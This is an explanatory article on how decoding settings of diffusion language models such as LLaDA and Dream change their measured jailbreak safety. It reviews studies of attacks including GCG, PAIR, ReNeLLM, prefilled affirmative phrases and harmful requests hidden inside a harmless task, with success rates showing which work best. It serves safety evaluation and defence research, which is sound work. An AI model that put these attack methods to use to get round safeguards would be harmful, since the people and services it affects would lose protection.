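# How decoding settings change the measured safety of diffusion language models

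## How a diffusion language model writes a reply, and the settings that govern it

A diffusion language model writes a reply by filling in blanks. It starts with a row of placeholders, called masks, and replaces them with text over several passes, often filling in a word near the end of a sentence before one in the middle. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending only on the text before it. Diffusion became familiar through image generators, which start with random noise and gradually remove it, and researchers have since applied the idea to text.

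The main attraction of diffusion language models is speed. An autoregressive model runs its whole network once for every token. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, raises this to three to six tokens per pass. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026) writes blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass.

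Whoever runs a diffusion language model must choose how many passes the model makes, how much space to reserve for the answer, how much of that space to work on at once, and which words to keep after each pass. These choices hardly arise with an autoregressive model. Together with temperature and guidance, they make up the decoding configuration. The configuration affects how often the model complies with harmful requests, so a safety score applies to a model and configuration together. Most of the published evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 papers on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the findings may not hold for larger systems.

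### From a row of masks to a reply

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict masked tokens. For each training text, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masked each token with that probability, so the network trained on texts ranging from nearly complete to almost entirely masked. Unlike an autoregressive network, it uses the context on both sides of a gap. For the chat version, they masked only the reply and left the prompt intact.

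Writing a reply runs this process backwards. The program that does so, the decoder, works as follows.

1. It places a row of masks after the prompt. The length of the row is the reply length.
2. The network computes, for all masked positions at once, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoder picks a candidate token for each position.
3. The decoder commits some of the candidates, which then stay in place as context for everything that follows. At all the other positions it puts the mask back.
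4. It runs the network again on the partly filled row, and carries on until no mask remains.

Each round of prediction and selection is a denoising step. After the last step, LLaDA's decoder cuts the reply at the first end-of-text token, according to *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026).

Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, the reply length is six tokens, each word counts as one token, and the decoder has three steps. On the first pass, the network fills all six positions with candidates. It gives high probability to "The" at the start and "Paris" at the end, and the decoder commits those two. The decoder discards the four candidates in the middle, which may not fit together because the network computed each without reference to the others. On the second pass, the network computes new candidates based on "The" and "Paris", and the decoder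 commits "capital" and "France". The third pass fills in "of" and "is".

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, a study of attacks on diffusion models and a defence against them, give the update as a rule with three cases. Let $y_i^{n}$ be the token at position $i$ after step $n$, and $\hat{y}_i^{n}$ the candidate for that position. Let $M_n$ be the set of positions that still hold a mask when step $n$ begins, and $I_n$ the $k$ positions within it that the decoder selects. Then:

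$$
y_i^{n} =
\begin{cases}
\hat{y}_i^{n} & \text{if } i \in I_n \quad \text{(commit the candidate)}\\
\text{mask} & \text{if } i \in M_n \setminus I_n \quad \text{(drop the candidate)}\\
y_i^{n-1} & \text{if } i \notin M_n \quad \text{(keep what is already there)}
\end{cases}
$$

The usual name for the selection, "remasking", is misleading, because the standard decoder never masks a committed word again. The middle case covers only positions that held a mask at the start of the step, so remasking just discards the guesses that the step did not commit. Likewise, in Nie and colleagues' equation for the reverse process, a token that is no longer masked stays as it is with probability 1. Their ranking procedure keeps committed tokens in place by giving them a confidence of 1, the highest possible value. A word committed on the first pass therefore conditions every later pass, whether or not it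 was a good choice.

Some decoders can revise tokens they have already written. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) tested one such sampler on LLaDA with 32-token replies. The sampler first writes 28 tokens in the ordinary way. It then spends 32 further steps masking and replacing the least confident tokens, one at a time on an arithmetic puzzle and four at a time on a truthfulness test, before filling the remaining gaps. DiffusionGemma departs further from the standard design. It starts with random words instead of masks, and at each step it accepts the words at the positions where the network is most certain and replaces the rest with new random words. Accepted words can still change until the block of 256 tokens is finished. A safety argument that relies on early words being final applies to LLaDA's standard decoder, but would need fresh evidence for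 either of these.

### Steps, reply length and block length

The number of denoising steps, $N$, determines how many tokens the decoder commits at a time. Under the even schedule that Nie and colleagues use by default, a step that lowers the masked share of the reply from $t$ to $s$ leaves a fraction $s/t$ of the masked positions masked. With $N$ equal steps, step $n$ lowers the masked share by $1/N$, from $(N-n+1)/N$ to $(N-n)/N$, so a reply of length $L$ gains $L/N$ tokens at every step. For a reply of 128 tokens, 128 steps commit one token each, 64 steps commit two, and 32 steps commit four.

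The block length, $B$, is the number of positions the decoder works on together. If $B$ is smaller than the reply length, $L$, the decoder completes the blocks one at a time from left to right, using the diffusion procedure only within each block. The reply then has $L/B$ blocks, and the steps are divided among them. For example, a 128-token reply with a block length of 32 has four blocks, so a total of 64 steps gives 16 to each.

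| Reply length | Block length | Total steps | Blocks | Steps per block | Tokens committed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| 128 | 128 | 32 | 1 | 32 | 4 |
| 128 | 32 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 128 | 32 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Changing the block length doesn't change the last column, but it does change where the early tokens can go. With a single block of 128, the first two tokens the decoder commits may land anywhere, including the closing sentence. With blocks of 32, they must land in the first quarter, and the decoder writes nothing past that quarter until it is final. At a block length of 1, the decoder writes left to right, like an autoregressive model.

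Using fewer steps makes a reply faster but usually worse, because the model chooses the tokens it commits in the same step independently of one another. Google DeepMind notes that this can produce local inconsistencies and grammatical conflicts. Nie and colleagues fixed the reply length at 1,024 tokens for the base version of LLaDA and found that accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval) improved as the number of steps rose towards 1,024, or one token per step. The number of steps a model needs also depends on its training. After supervised training alone, DiffusionGemma often broke down into repeated words with 48 steps, and it kept improving up to 192. After a second stage of training, partly aimed at working in few steps, 48 steps were enough and more helped little.

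The reply length has to be set in advance, because the masks are part of the network's input from the first pass. The network fills surplus positions with end-of-text tokens, which the decoder removes. Nie and colleagues found that reply length made little difference to LLaDA-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 75.3% at 256 tokens, 73.8% at 512 and 75.3% at 1,024, with half as many steps as tokens in each case. But GSM8K tests mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, so this result doesn't show that reply length has equally little effect on refusals.

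Operators have good reason to care about block length because it can affect how many coding problems a model solves. In *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025), LLaDA-8B-Instruct solved 46.3% of HumanEval problems with blocks of 16, against 40.9% with blocks of 1 and 17.1% with a single block of 512. The best block length varied by task. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, blocks of 1 and 16 scored almost the same (38.8% and 39.2%), and on the harder LiveCodeBench, blocks of 1 did better.

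Even a single model has no standard configuration. Nie and colleagues evaluated LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 256 tokens in blocks of 8 for GSM8K, 512 tokens in blocks of 32 for HumanEval, and one block of 256 for the competition problems in MATH. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) tried five reply lengths and five block lengths and reported the best results. This is a defensible way to show what a model can do on a capability benchmark. A safety test that chose its settings this way would report the model's best score, but testers usually want to know something closer to its worst.

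### Which predictions the decoder commits

In the theory of masked diffusion, the decoder should choose at random which candidates to commit, as random remasking does. The usual rule, low-confidence remasking, instead commits the $k$ candidates to which the network gave the highest probability and masks the rest again. Nie and colleagues present it as a heuristic, similar to those that make autoregressive models pick more probable words, and they adopted it because it worked better.

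It does not always work better. Their ablation on GSM8K (512 tokens, 256 steps) shows how much the rule depends on the other settings:

| Rule | LLaDA 8B Base | LLaDA-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random remasking | 52.3% | 72.0% |
| Low-confidence remasking, no blocks | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Low-confidence remasking, blocks of 32 | 64.4% | 73.8% |

The collapse to 12.9% happened because the team padded short replies with end-of-text tokens during instruction training, so the chat model had seen many of them. When a rule commits the most confident predictions first, the model produces far too many end-of-text tokens and its answer gets worse. Dividing the reply into blocks fixes this. Low-confidence remasking has a large advantage where the configuration suits it. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* reports that on HumanEval, low-confidence remasking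 beat random remasking by 33.0 percentage points for LLaDA-1.5 and 35.4 points for Dream-Coder, a programming model. Switching to random remasking for safety could therefore greatly reduce code quality.

A confidence threshold replaces the fixed number $k$. The decoder commits every prediction whose probability exceeds the threshold and keeps the other positions masked, so the number of steps varies with the text. If no prediction exceeds the threshold, the decoder still has to commit something, normally its most confident prediction, or it would never finish. Fast-dLLM, a method for speeding up existing diffusion models, popularised this rule. *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) contrasts it with the baseline decoder, which unmasks a fixed number of tokens per step. If 20 positions in a block of 32 exceed the threshold on the first pass, the decoder commits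 all 20 at once. A schedule of two tokens per step would take ten passes to commit that many, and would reconsider the remaining positions after each pass.

The arithmetic in the table of steps above doesn't apply under a threshold. A block of 32 tokens may take anywhere from one pass to 32, depending on the text, and a formulaic opening takes fewer passes than one the model is uncertain about. Similarly, DiffusionGemma runs for at most 48 steps and stops earlier once its average uncertainty is very low and two consecutive passes agree on every token.

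Work on speeding up these models commonly uses the threshold. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) runs Fast-dLLM with a threshold of 0.9 and blocks of 32, following its official implementation. *Flash-dLLM* (2026) defaults to a threshold of 0.9, blocks of 16 and a generation length of 512. Li and colleagues, by contrast, ran their main safety experiments on LLaDA with a fixed schedule of 64 steps for 128 tokens in a single block. Anyone who uses an accelerated decoder is therefore running the model under somewhat different conditions from those that produced the safety scores.

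### Temperature and guidance

Temperature controls how often the decoder picks a token other than the most probable one. The decoder divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution and a value above 1 flattens it. At 0, the decoder always picks the most probable token. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their main tests. DiffusionGemma lowers its temperature from 0.8 to 0.4 over each block, so its token choices vary more in the early passes than in the late ones.

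In a diffusion decoder with low-confidence remasking, unlike in an autoregressive model, temperature changes the order in which the reply fills up as well as the words. If the decoder draws an unlikely word for some position, it will probably mask that position again and fill it later. A temperature of 0 makes decoding repeatable only if the remasking rule is deterministic. With random remasking, two runs at temperature 0 can commit different positions first and end in different replies.

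Classifier-free guidance strengthens the pull of the prompt. The decoder runs the network twice, once with the prompt $p$ and once with masks $m$ in its place, and combines the two results. If $r$ stands for the partly filled reply, the adjusted probability of a token $x$ is

$$
\tilde{P}(x \mid p, r) \propto \frac{P(x \mid p, r)^{1+w}}{P(x \mid m, r)^{w}}
$$

where $w$ sets the strength and $w = 0$ switches guidance off. Take two candidate words. One has probability 0.6 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, and the other has 0.3 with the prompt and 0.6 without it. Unguided, the decoder prefers the first by two to one. At $w = 1$ their scores become $0.36/0.3 = 1.2$ and $0.09/0.6 = 0.15$, and the preference rises to eight to one. Nie and colleagues searched strengths from 0 to 2 on several benchmarks that score ready-made answers, but left guidance off when the model had to write its own, to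 save computation. Li and colleagues also left it off, so their safety results have no bearing on what strong guidance would do to a harmful prompt.

Autoregressive models also have a temperature setting, and developers can apply guidance to them, since the guidance formula needs only two sets of probabilities. They have no block length, remasking rule or confidence threshold, and no number of steps to choose, because in ordinary decoding the length of the text fixes the number of passes. Their nearest equivalent to a diffusion model's reply length is a cap on output, which cuts the text off without changing the words before the cut. A safety evaluation written for autoregressive models may therefore record the temperature and output cap but leave most of a diffusion model's configuration unstated.

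### The models in the safety studies, and newer ones

Five models recur in the safety research.

- LLaDA-8B-Instruct is the chat version of LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues tuned on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and replies, without any reinforcement learning for alignment.
- LLaDA-1.5 is the same model after further training on preferences between answers, mainly to improve its mathematics and coding.
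- Dream-7B has the same network configuration as the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. Its developers report in *Dream 7B* (2025) that they trained it on 580 billion tokens and then on 1.8 million instruction pairs. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), it started from the weights of an autoregressive model.
- MMaDA handles images as well as text, and can generate both.
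- Gemini Diffusion is an experimental model from Google DeepMind. Its weights are not public.

Li and colleagues tested the four open models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Dream, Gemini Diffusion and both versions of LLaDA.

By late 2026 these were no longer the largest or the fastest diffusion models. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released with open weights, has 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active at a time. Google DeepMind compares its speed with that of the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and Mercury 2, a commercial model available only through an API. It also lists ByteDance's Seed Diffusion among recent systems. Neither of the two safety studies covers any of these newer models. Some decoding research still uses the older ones, including the experiments in *Flash-dLLM*,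 from September 2026, which run on LLaDA-1.5.

### Requests, judges and rates

A safety test sends a model a fixed set of requests and scores its replies. Much of the safety testing of diffusion models uses four sets. AdvBench contains 500 harmful requests written as plain instructions. JailbreakBench lists 100 distinct kinds of misuse. HarmBench is a standard framework for comparing attacks and refusals. The part of WildJailbreak that Li and colleagues used disguises each harmful request with two to seven tactics that people have tried on real chatbots. Plain and disguised requests test different things, and a model may refuse nearly all of the plain ones but comply with many of the disguised ones.

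Each reply is then classified as safe or unsafe using a keyword list, a trained classifier, another language model or a human judge. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, whether each reply was safe. To follow how safety develops over the denoising steps, He and colleagues counted a sample as safe if it contained a phrase from a prepared list. The two methods can classify the same text differently.

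The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model complied. For $J$ requests with replies $r_1, \dots, r_J$,

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}\{\text{Judge}(r_j) = \text{harmful}\}
$$

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Testers should report it separately for harmful requests, where a high rate is desirable, and for harmless ones, where a high rate means the model is turning away ordinary users. On harmful requests, the refusal rate and ASR need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor an answer. This matters for diffusion models because the setting that reduced LLaDA-8B-Instruct's score on mathematics to 12.9% would presumably ruin a harmful answer too. A judge who looks only for harm would record the ruined answer as safe. Testers should therefore report a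 low ASR together with a refusal rate or some measure of quality.

Attack success rates (ASR) differ widely between models even when the configuration barely changes. With no defence, 64 steps, 128 tokens and a temperature of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured an ASR on WildJailbreak of 3.3% for Dream-7B, 24.0% for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, 27.4% for LLaDA-1.5 and 72.8% for MMaDA.

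## The view that repeated denoising filters out unsafe text

Attacks built for autoregressive models tend to be less effective against diffusion models. He et al. think the decoding procedure is the reason. On their account, an attack may push the model towards compliance in the early passes, but each later pass moves the reply back towards a refusal, and after enough passes little of the attack's effect is left. They call this a "safety blessing". If they are right, more denoising steps should make a model safer, and an operator who cuts steps for speed loses some protection as well as some quality.

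### The distance to the safety region

He and colleagues number the steps backwards, so that $x_T$ is the fully masked row and $x_0$ is the finished reply. Because the decoder samples its tokens, each $x_t$ is a random text with a probability distribution. Let $\mathcal{S}$, the safety region, be the set of all safe texts. Their distance to it is

$$
D(x_t, \mathcal{S}) = 1 - \mathbb{P}[x_t \in \mathcal{S}]
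$$

The distance at step $t$ is the probability that the text at that step is unsafe. A distance of 0.3 for $x_0$ means that three in ten finished replies are unsafe.

Nobody can write down the set of all safe texts, so He and colleagues estimate the distance with keywords. At each step they draw $N$ samples from the model and check each one for any of 28 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If $m$ of the samples contain at least one of these phrases, the estimated distance is the share that contain none:

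$$
\hat{D}(x_t, \mathcal{S}) = \frac{N - m}{N}
$$

The estimate, averaged over 100 JailbreakBench requests, fell as denoising went on when LLaDA-1.5 was attacked with GCG, an automated method that needs the model's weights.

From this they move to an assumption. At every step, they suppose, the distance shrinks by some factor $\alpha_t$ that is at least 0 and less than 1:

$$
D(x_{t-1}, \mathcal{S}) \le \alpha_t \, D(x_t, \mathcal{S})
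$$

They offer this as a hypothesis and do not derive it. The idea is that denoising moves text towards the outputs to which the network assigns the highest probability, and safety training should have made those outputs refusals.

The proposition follows by repetition. Suppose that an attack has left the distance at no more than $\delta$ with $t^*$ steps still to run. One step brings the distance to at most $\alpha_{t^*}\delta$, the next multiplies that by $\alpha_{t^*-1}$, and so on down to the finished reply:

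$$
D(x_0, \mathcal{S}) \le \delta \prod_{t=1}^{t^*} \alpha_t
$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, a constant factor of 0.9 and 20 steps remaining, the bound is $0.9 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.11. The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether the factors are below 1, for which attacks, and by how much.

### How much the attack scores show

He and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests against LLaDA-1.5, and contrast this with about 50% for Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size. The 50% comes from *AttnGCG*, in which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on 100 requests from a different benchmark, AdvBench. They counted a reply as a success if its first few tokens contained no refusal keyword. When GPT-4 judged the replies instead, the success rate was 42%.

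GCG's score depends heavily on the benchmark. In the same experiments, with GPT-4 as judge, it scored 48% on Llama-2-Chat-7B. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on Llama-2-7B with their own requests and judge and got 3%. They attribute the lower scores mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge. In their tests, GCG scored 80% on Vicuna, another autoregressive model. LLaDA-1.5's 16% is therefore between the scores of two autoregressive models on the same benchmark, and much closer to the lower one.

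Another problem with using this result as evidence for denoising is that He and colleagues forced LLaDA-1.5 to decode strictly from left to right, to make the comparison with autoregressive models fair. This removes most of what distinguishes diffusion decoding, since the decoder commits the first word of the reply after a single pass. If the model still resisted GCG under those conditions, its training is at least as likely an explanation as its decoder.

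He and colleagues did use ordinary diffusion decoding, with 128 tokens and 32 steps, to test black-box attacks, which require only sending prompts and reading replies. They ran three published attacks, PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM, as well as the plain requests. The table gives the attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o on JailbreakBench and by a fine-tuned Llama model on HarmBench. The last row shows the exception they found, in which the harmful request is placed inside a larger harmless task.

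| Attack | JailbreakBench: LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | HarmBench: LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 15% | 10% | 0% | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| PAIR | 18% | 16% | 8% | 33% | 35% | 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 12% | 16% | 5% | 8% | 11% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% | 64% | 11% | 44% | 46% | 6% |
| Request inside a harmless task | 86% | 87% | 33% | 78% | 79% | 14% |

On HarmBench, the published attacks all scored lower on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o, a commercial autoregressive model. This is the best evidence for the view, because the attacks and the benchmark are the same for both kinds of model. But GPT-4o also differs from LLaDA in size, training data and safety training, any of which could change how well an attack works. Dream and Qwen2.5-7B, which share a network configuration, would have been a closer comparison, but He and colleagues did not test Qwen.

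Some of the low scores also look more like failed answers than refusals. On HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo got harmful replies from LLaDA for 8% of requests, against 22% for the plain requests. Yet by keyword count, 65% of the replies to AutoDAN-Turbo contained no refusal phrase, so more than half of all the replies were neither recognisable refusals nor harmful in the judge's view. If denoising had steered these replies towards refusal, many more of them should have been refusals. It seems likelier that the attack's rewording obscured the request, or that the model could not give a useful answer.

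The differences between the diffusion models are also a problem for the theory. All three ran with the same number of steps, but plain JailbreakBench requests succeeded 15% of the time on LLaDA and never on Dream. The theory allows the factors to differ between models, but then the protection comes from whatever set those factors, most likely training.

### Requests inside a larger harmless task

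He and colleagues noticed that ReNeLLM did far better than the other published attacks, and they tested its two parts separately to find out why. ReNeLLM rewords the request and places it inside a larger task. With rewording alone, its success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 63% to 9% on LLaDA and from 64% to 10% on LLaDA-1.5. The last row of the table gives the scores for placement alone, which needs no access to the model's weights or decoder and no second model to refine the prompts. A small trial on Gemini Diffusion suggests that at least one proprietary system has the same weakness.

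To explain the exception, they estimated each factor as the ratio of the distances at two consecutive steps, and multiplied the ratios over the whole run. The product was well below 1 for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, and close to 1 for ReNeLLM and for requests placed inside a harmless task. They conclude that such requests avoid the stepwise reduction.

That is less of an explanation than it looks. When consecutive ratios are multiplied, everything between the first and last terms cancels:

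$$
\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\hat{D}(x_{t-1}, \mathcal{S})}{\hat{D}(x_t, \mathcal{S})} = \frac{\hat{D}(x_0, \mathcal{S})}{\hat{D}(x_T, \mathcal{S})}
$$

If the estimate starts near 1, the product is just the share of finished replies with no refusal phrase. He and colleagues also report that share as their keyword-based attack success rate, using the same list of phrases. On LLaDA-1.5 it was 63% for both PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, 97% for ReNeLLM and 93% for requests placed inside a harmless task. So a product close to 1 shows only that the model rarely refuses these requests and doesn't explain why.

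They come closer to an explanation when they suggest that Gemini Diffusion gives priority to finishing the outer task and produces the harmful content along with it. In that case the denoising passes may be working as they do for other prompts, moving the reply towards text to which the network assigns high probability. That text is usually a refusal when the prompt is a plainly worded harmful request, but it is the completed task when the prompt is a half-finished one.

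The exception did not hold when Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also tested ReNeLLM and PAIR on LLaDA-8B-Instruct in *Beyond Token Positions*. They found the reverse order, with ReNeLLM's nested requests succeeding 0.33% of the time and PAIR 48%, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The difference in judges may explain part of the reversal, and the prompts and decoding settings may also have differed. Even so, PAIR's 48% success rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that denoising protects a model against attacks built for autoregressive models.

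### What a keyword estimate can register

The keyword estimate is the only measurement of the distance that He and colleagues have, and it doesn't match their definition very well. They approximate the safety region as the set of texts made up entirely of entries from a safe dictionary, but the estimate counts a text as safe if it contains any one listed phrase. The list includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful reply that mentions in passing that something is illegal would count as safe, and a helpful soup recipe would count as unsafe. The distance that falls over the denoising steps is therefore closer to a distance from refusal-like wording. Chao and colleagues compared a similar phrase-matching judge with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. The two agreed 56% of the time, and the phrase matcher wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks.

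It is also unclear what text the check covers at an intermediate step. He and colleagues write that they draw $N$ independent samples from the model at each step, which could be read in two ways.

- If they checked only the committed text, the estimate must start at 1, because a row of masks contains no phrases. From there it can only fall or stay level, apart from sampling noise, because the standard decoder keeps what it has committed. The falling curve would then show that refusals get written down over time, which is true of any model that ever refuses, including one whose first pass settles the outcome.
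- If they checked full drafts, with the network's current candidates in every masked position, the estimate could go up as well as down. A steady fall would then be real evidence that drafts become more like refusals.

Even full drafts would not show everything, because the network can start to favour a refusal before any complete phrase appears. Wang, Shi and colleagues identified a set of tokens that safety training makes more likely on harmful prompts, and checked whether any of them was the network's top candidate at one of the first 16 positions. In runs of LLaDA-8B-Instruct that ended in an unsafe reply, such a token was the top candidate in 98% of cases, but the decoder committed one in only 4.1%. A count of refusal phrases in the committed text would miss almost all of this. It would show a distance from safety that stayed high throughout, even though the network had favoured a refusal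 for several steps before moving away from it. For those runs, the claim that every step brings the text closer to safety is probably false as well as unmeasured.

The published curves are also hard to reconcile with one another. On LLaDA-1.5, He and colleagues show the distance falling for the other attacks but staying high for ReNeLLM, and they base their explanation of the exception on that contrast. In an appendix, they plot the same four attacks on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream and describe a clear and steady fall for all four, which they take as support for the assumption. But by their own keyword count, 97% of LLaDA's replies to ReNeLLM contained no refusal phrase, the same share as for LLaDA-1.5. An estimate based on the same phrases cannot start above 1 and should end near 0.97, so it could fall by only about 0.03. On Dream the share was 82%, so a visible fall is possible there. For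 LLaDA, either the sampled runs refused much more often than the scored ones, or the check covered something other than finished replies, or the appendix's description is too broad. The LLaDA curve should not count as support for the assumption until someone settles which explanation is right.

A more direct way to test the proposition is to disturb a reply before decoding begins and see whether the denoising steps repair it. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this by placing an affirmative phrase in the otherwise masked reply, which requires control over the masked row. They used 128-token replies and requests from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 1.29% without the phrase, 93.93% with it at the opening and 29.71% with it three-quarters of the way through. On Dream, the corresponding figures were 1.92%, 74.12% and 5.11%. Dream's last figure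 is what He and colleagues would predict, because nearly all of the disturbance had gone by the end. In the other three cases the disturbance largely survived, although the decoder had all its steps left to remove it. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2026) likewise treats affirmative words in a half-finished reply as a vulnerability, and sets out to fix it with further training.

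### Whether more steps would mean more safety

Even if the assumption held for some class of attacks, it would not follow that running more steps makes the model safer, because He and colleagues assume a factor for each step without showing how that factor changes with the number of steps.

If each step multiplies the distance by 0.95, then 32 steps leave 0.19 of the original distance and 64 steps leave only 0.04. An operator would have good reason to run the extra steps. But with 64 steps, each step adds half as much text as with 32. If each step also filters proportionally less, its factor is the square root of 0.95, about 0.975, and 64 steps leave the same 0.19. The table extends both cases.

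| Steps | Factor fixed at 0.95: distance left | Factor that scales with step size | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.903 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.950 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.975 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.987 | 0.19 |

Each pass gives the network another chance to drop a bad candidate at a position that is still masked, which favours the fixed factor. However, the network's predictions change between passes because the decoder has committed new text, and smaller steps commit less of it. The truth may well lie between the two cases and may differ between attacks.

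Even factors that are always below 1 don't guarantee that the distance shrinks to zero. If the factors followed $1 - 1/(t+1)^2$ (0.75, 0.889, 0.938 and so on), their product would never fall below 0.5, however many steps the decoder ran. He and colleagues write that enough steps can make the added risk arbitrarily small. That would follow if the factors stayed below some fixed number less than 1, but this is a stronger assumption than the one they state. The number of steps is also limited. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) describes the standard sampler for masked diffusion as using no more steps than the reply has tokens, which means at most 128 steps for He and colleagues' replies.

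According to *From Bits to Rounds* (2025), committing one token per step in random order is equivalent to autoregressive generation in which the tokens may come in any order. Adding steps therefore brings the decoder closer to the distribution the network learnt in training, which need not consist only of safe text. Extra steps should make the output safer, up to a point, when the network has learnt to refuse a request but a coarse schedule garbles the refusal by committing several ill-matched words at once. But if the network has learnt to complete the task it is given, extra steps should help it do so, even when the result is unsafe. The decoders in these studies use low-confidence remasking, which departs from random order, so the equivalence is only approximate for them.

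Running the same attacks at several step counts would settle the question by showing whether the remaining distance changes, preferably with a judge that evaluates the full replies instead of only searching them for phrases. He et al. varied the number of steps and the reply length, but only for requests inside a harmless task, where they say the filter hardly operates.

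## The view that the decoding rule discards refusals

Li and colleagues (ICLR 2026) think the decoder often moves a reply away from refusal, whereas He and colleagues expect repeated denoising to move it back towards refusal. On Li and colleagues' account, the network frequently has a refusal among its candidates, but the usual remasking rule drops it because a complying word elsewhere in the reply scored higher. The decoder then builds the rest of the reply around the complying word. If they are right, an operator could make an existing model safer by changing the rule, without further training.

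### Refusing and complying words in the same step

A diffusion model can predict a refusing word and a complying word for different positions in the same pass, whereas an autoregressive model chooses between them for a single position. Low-confidence remasking then ranks the two predictions by probability. Suppose the network gives a complying word at the first position a probability of 0.95 and a refusing word at the third position a probability of 0.80. A decoder that commits one token per step keeps the complying word and masks the third position again. On the next pass, the network predicts the third position with the complying word as context, and may no longer favour a refusal there.

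Li and colleagues looked for this competition in LLaDA-8B-Instruct by recording the probabilities at the first eight positions over the first three steps. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, "sorry" and "Here" both had high probability at different positions in layer 27, a deep layer. By the output layer, one had become more probable than the other. This suggests a mechanism but doesn't show that the ranking decides the outcome, because they examined only five requests of each kind and the decoder ranks candidates from the output layer alone. Wang and colleagues later found a refusing top candidate in nearly all unsafe runs, but the decoder committed one in very few, which is stronger evidence that refusals disappear during decoding.

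### Low-confidence against random remasking

Li and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with random remasking, keeping the rest of the configuration the same for the attacks. Two of the four attacks need only a prompt. WildJailbreak supplies ready-made requests, and AutoDAN (distinct from AutoDAN-Turbo) searches for prompts automatically. The other two, PAD and DIJA, target diffusion models specifically and need control over the masked row that the model fills in. The table gives attack success rates, with accuracy on GSM8K mathematics in the last column.

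| Model and rule | WildJailbreak | AutoDAN | PAD | DIJA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, low-confidence | 23.95% | 39.23% | 93.65% | 98.65% | 74.68% |
| LLaDA, random | 20.65% | 29.62% | 88.65% | 95.96% | 63.91% |
| Dream, low-confidence | 3.30% | 0.00% | 99.23% | 99.23% | 77.48% |
| Dream, random | 2.30% | 0.00% | 96.35% | 79.23% | 70.58% |

Random remasking never made a model less safe in these tests, but most of the gains are small. On WildJailbreak, LLaDA improved by 3.3 percentage points. The WildJailbreak scores are all multiples of 0.05%, which suggests the test used 2,000 requests. With that many requests, 3.3 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so the improvement is probably real.

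The introduction to the same study gives a much larger effect on WildJailbreak, about 10.3%. This doesn't match the table, where the difference is 3.3 points, or 13.8% of 23.95. The 9.6-point drop under AutoDAN is closer. The introduction's figure may come from a separate run, but the table gives both scores being compared, so 3.3 points is the better figure to use.

The rule made little difference to PAD and DIJA on LLaDA, which makes sense because in both attacks the attacker has already filled some of the row before the decoder ranks anything. The exception is DIJA on Dream, which fell by 20 points. PAD needs the same access but fell by only 2.9 points on Dream, so the exception has no obvious general explanation.

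### Randomness that fades over the steps

Fully random remasking cost LLaDA nearly 11 points on GSM8K. Li and colleagues therefore designed a compromise, which they call stochastic annealing remasking. The decoder ranks each candidate by a mixture of its confidence and a random number, and the random part shrinks as decoding proceeds. Let $c_i$ be the confidence of the candidate at position $i$, and $R_i$ a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. At step $n$ of $N$, the decoder commits the $k$ candidates with the highest values of

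$$
(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \text{where } \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right)
$$

The weight on randomness starts at $\alpha_0$ and falls linearly to 0 at the last step, where the rule is the same as ordinary low-confidence remasking.

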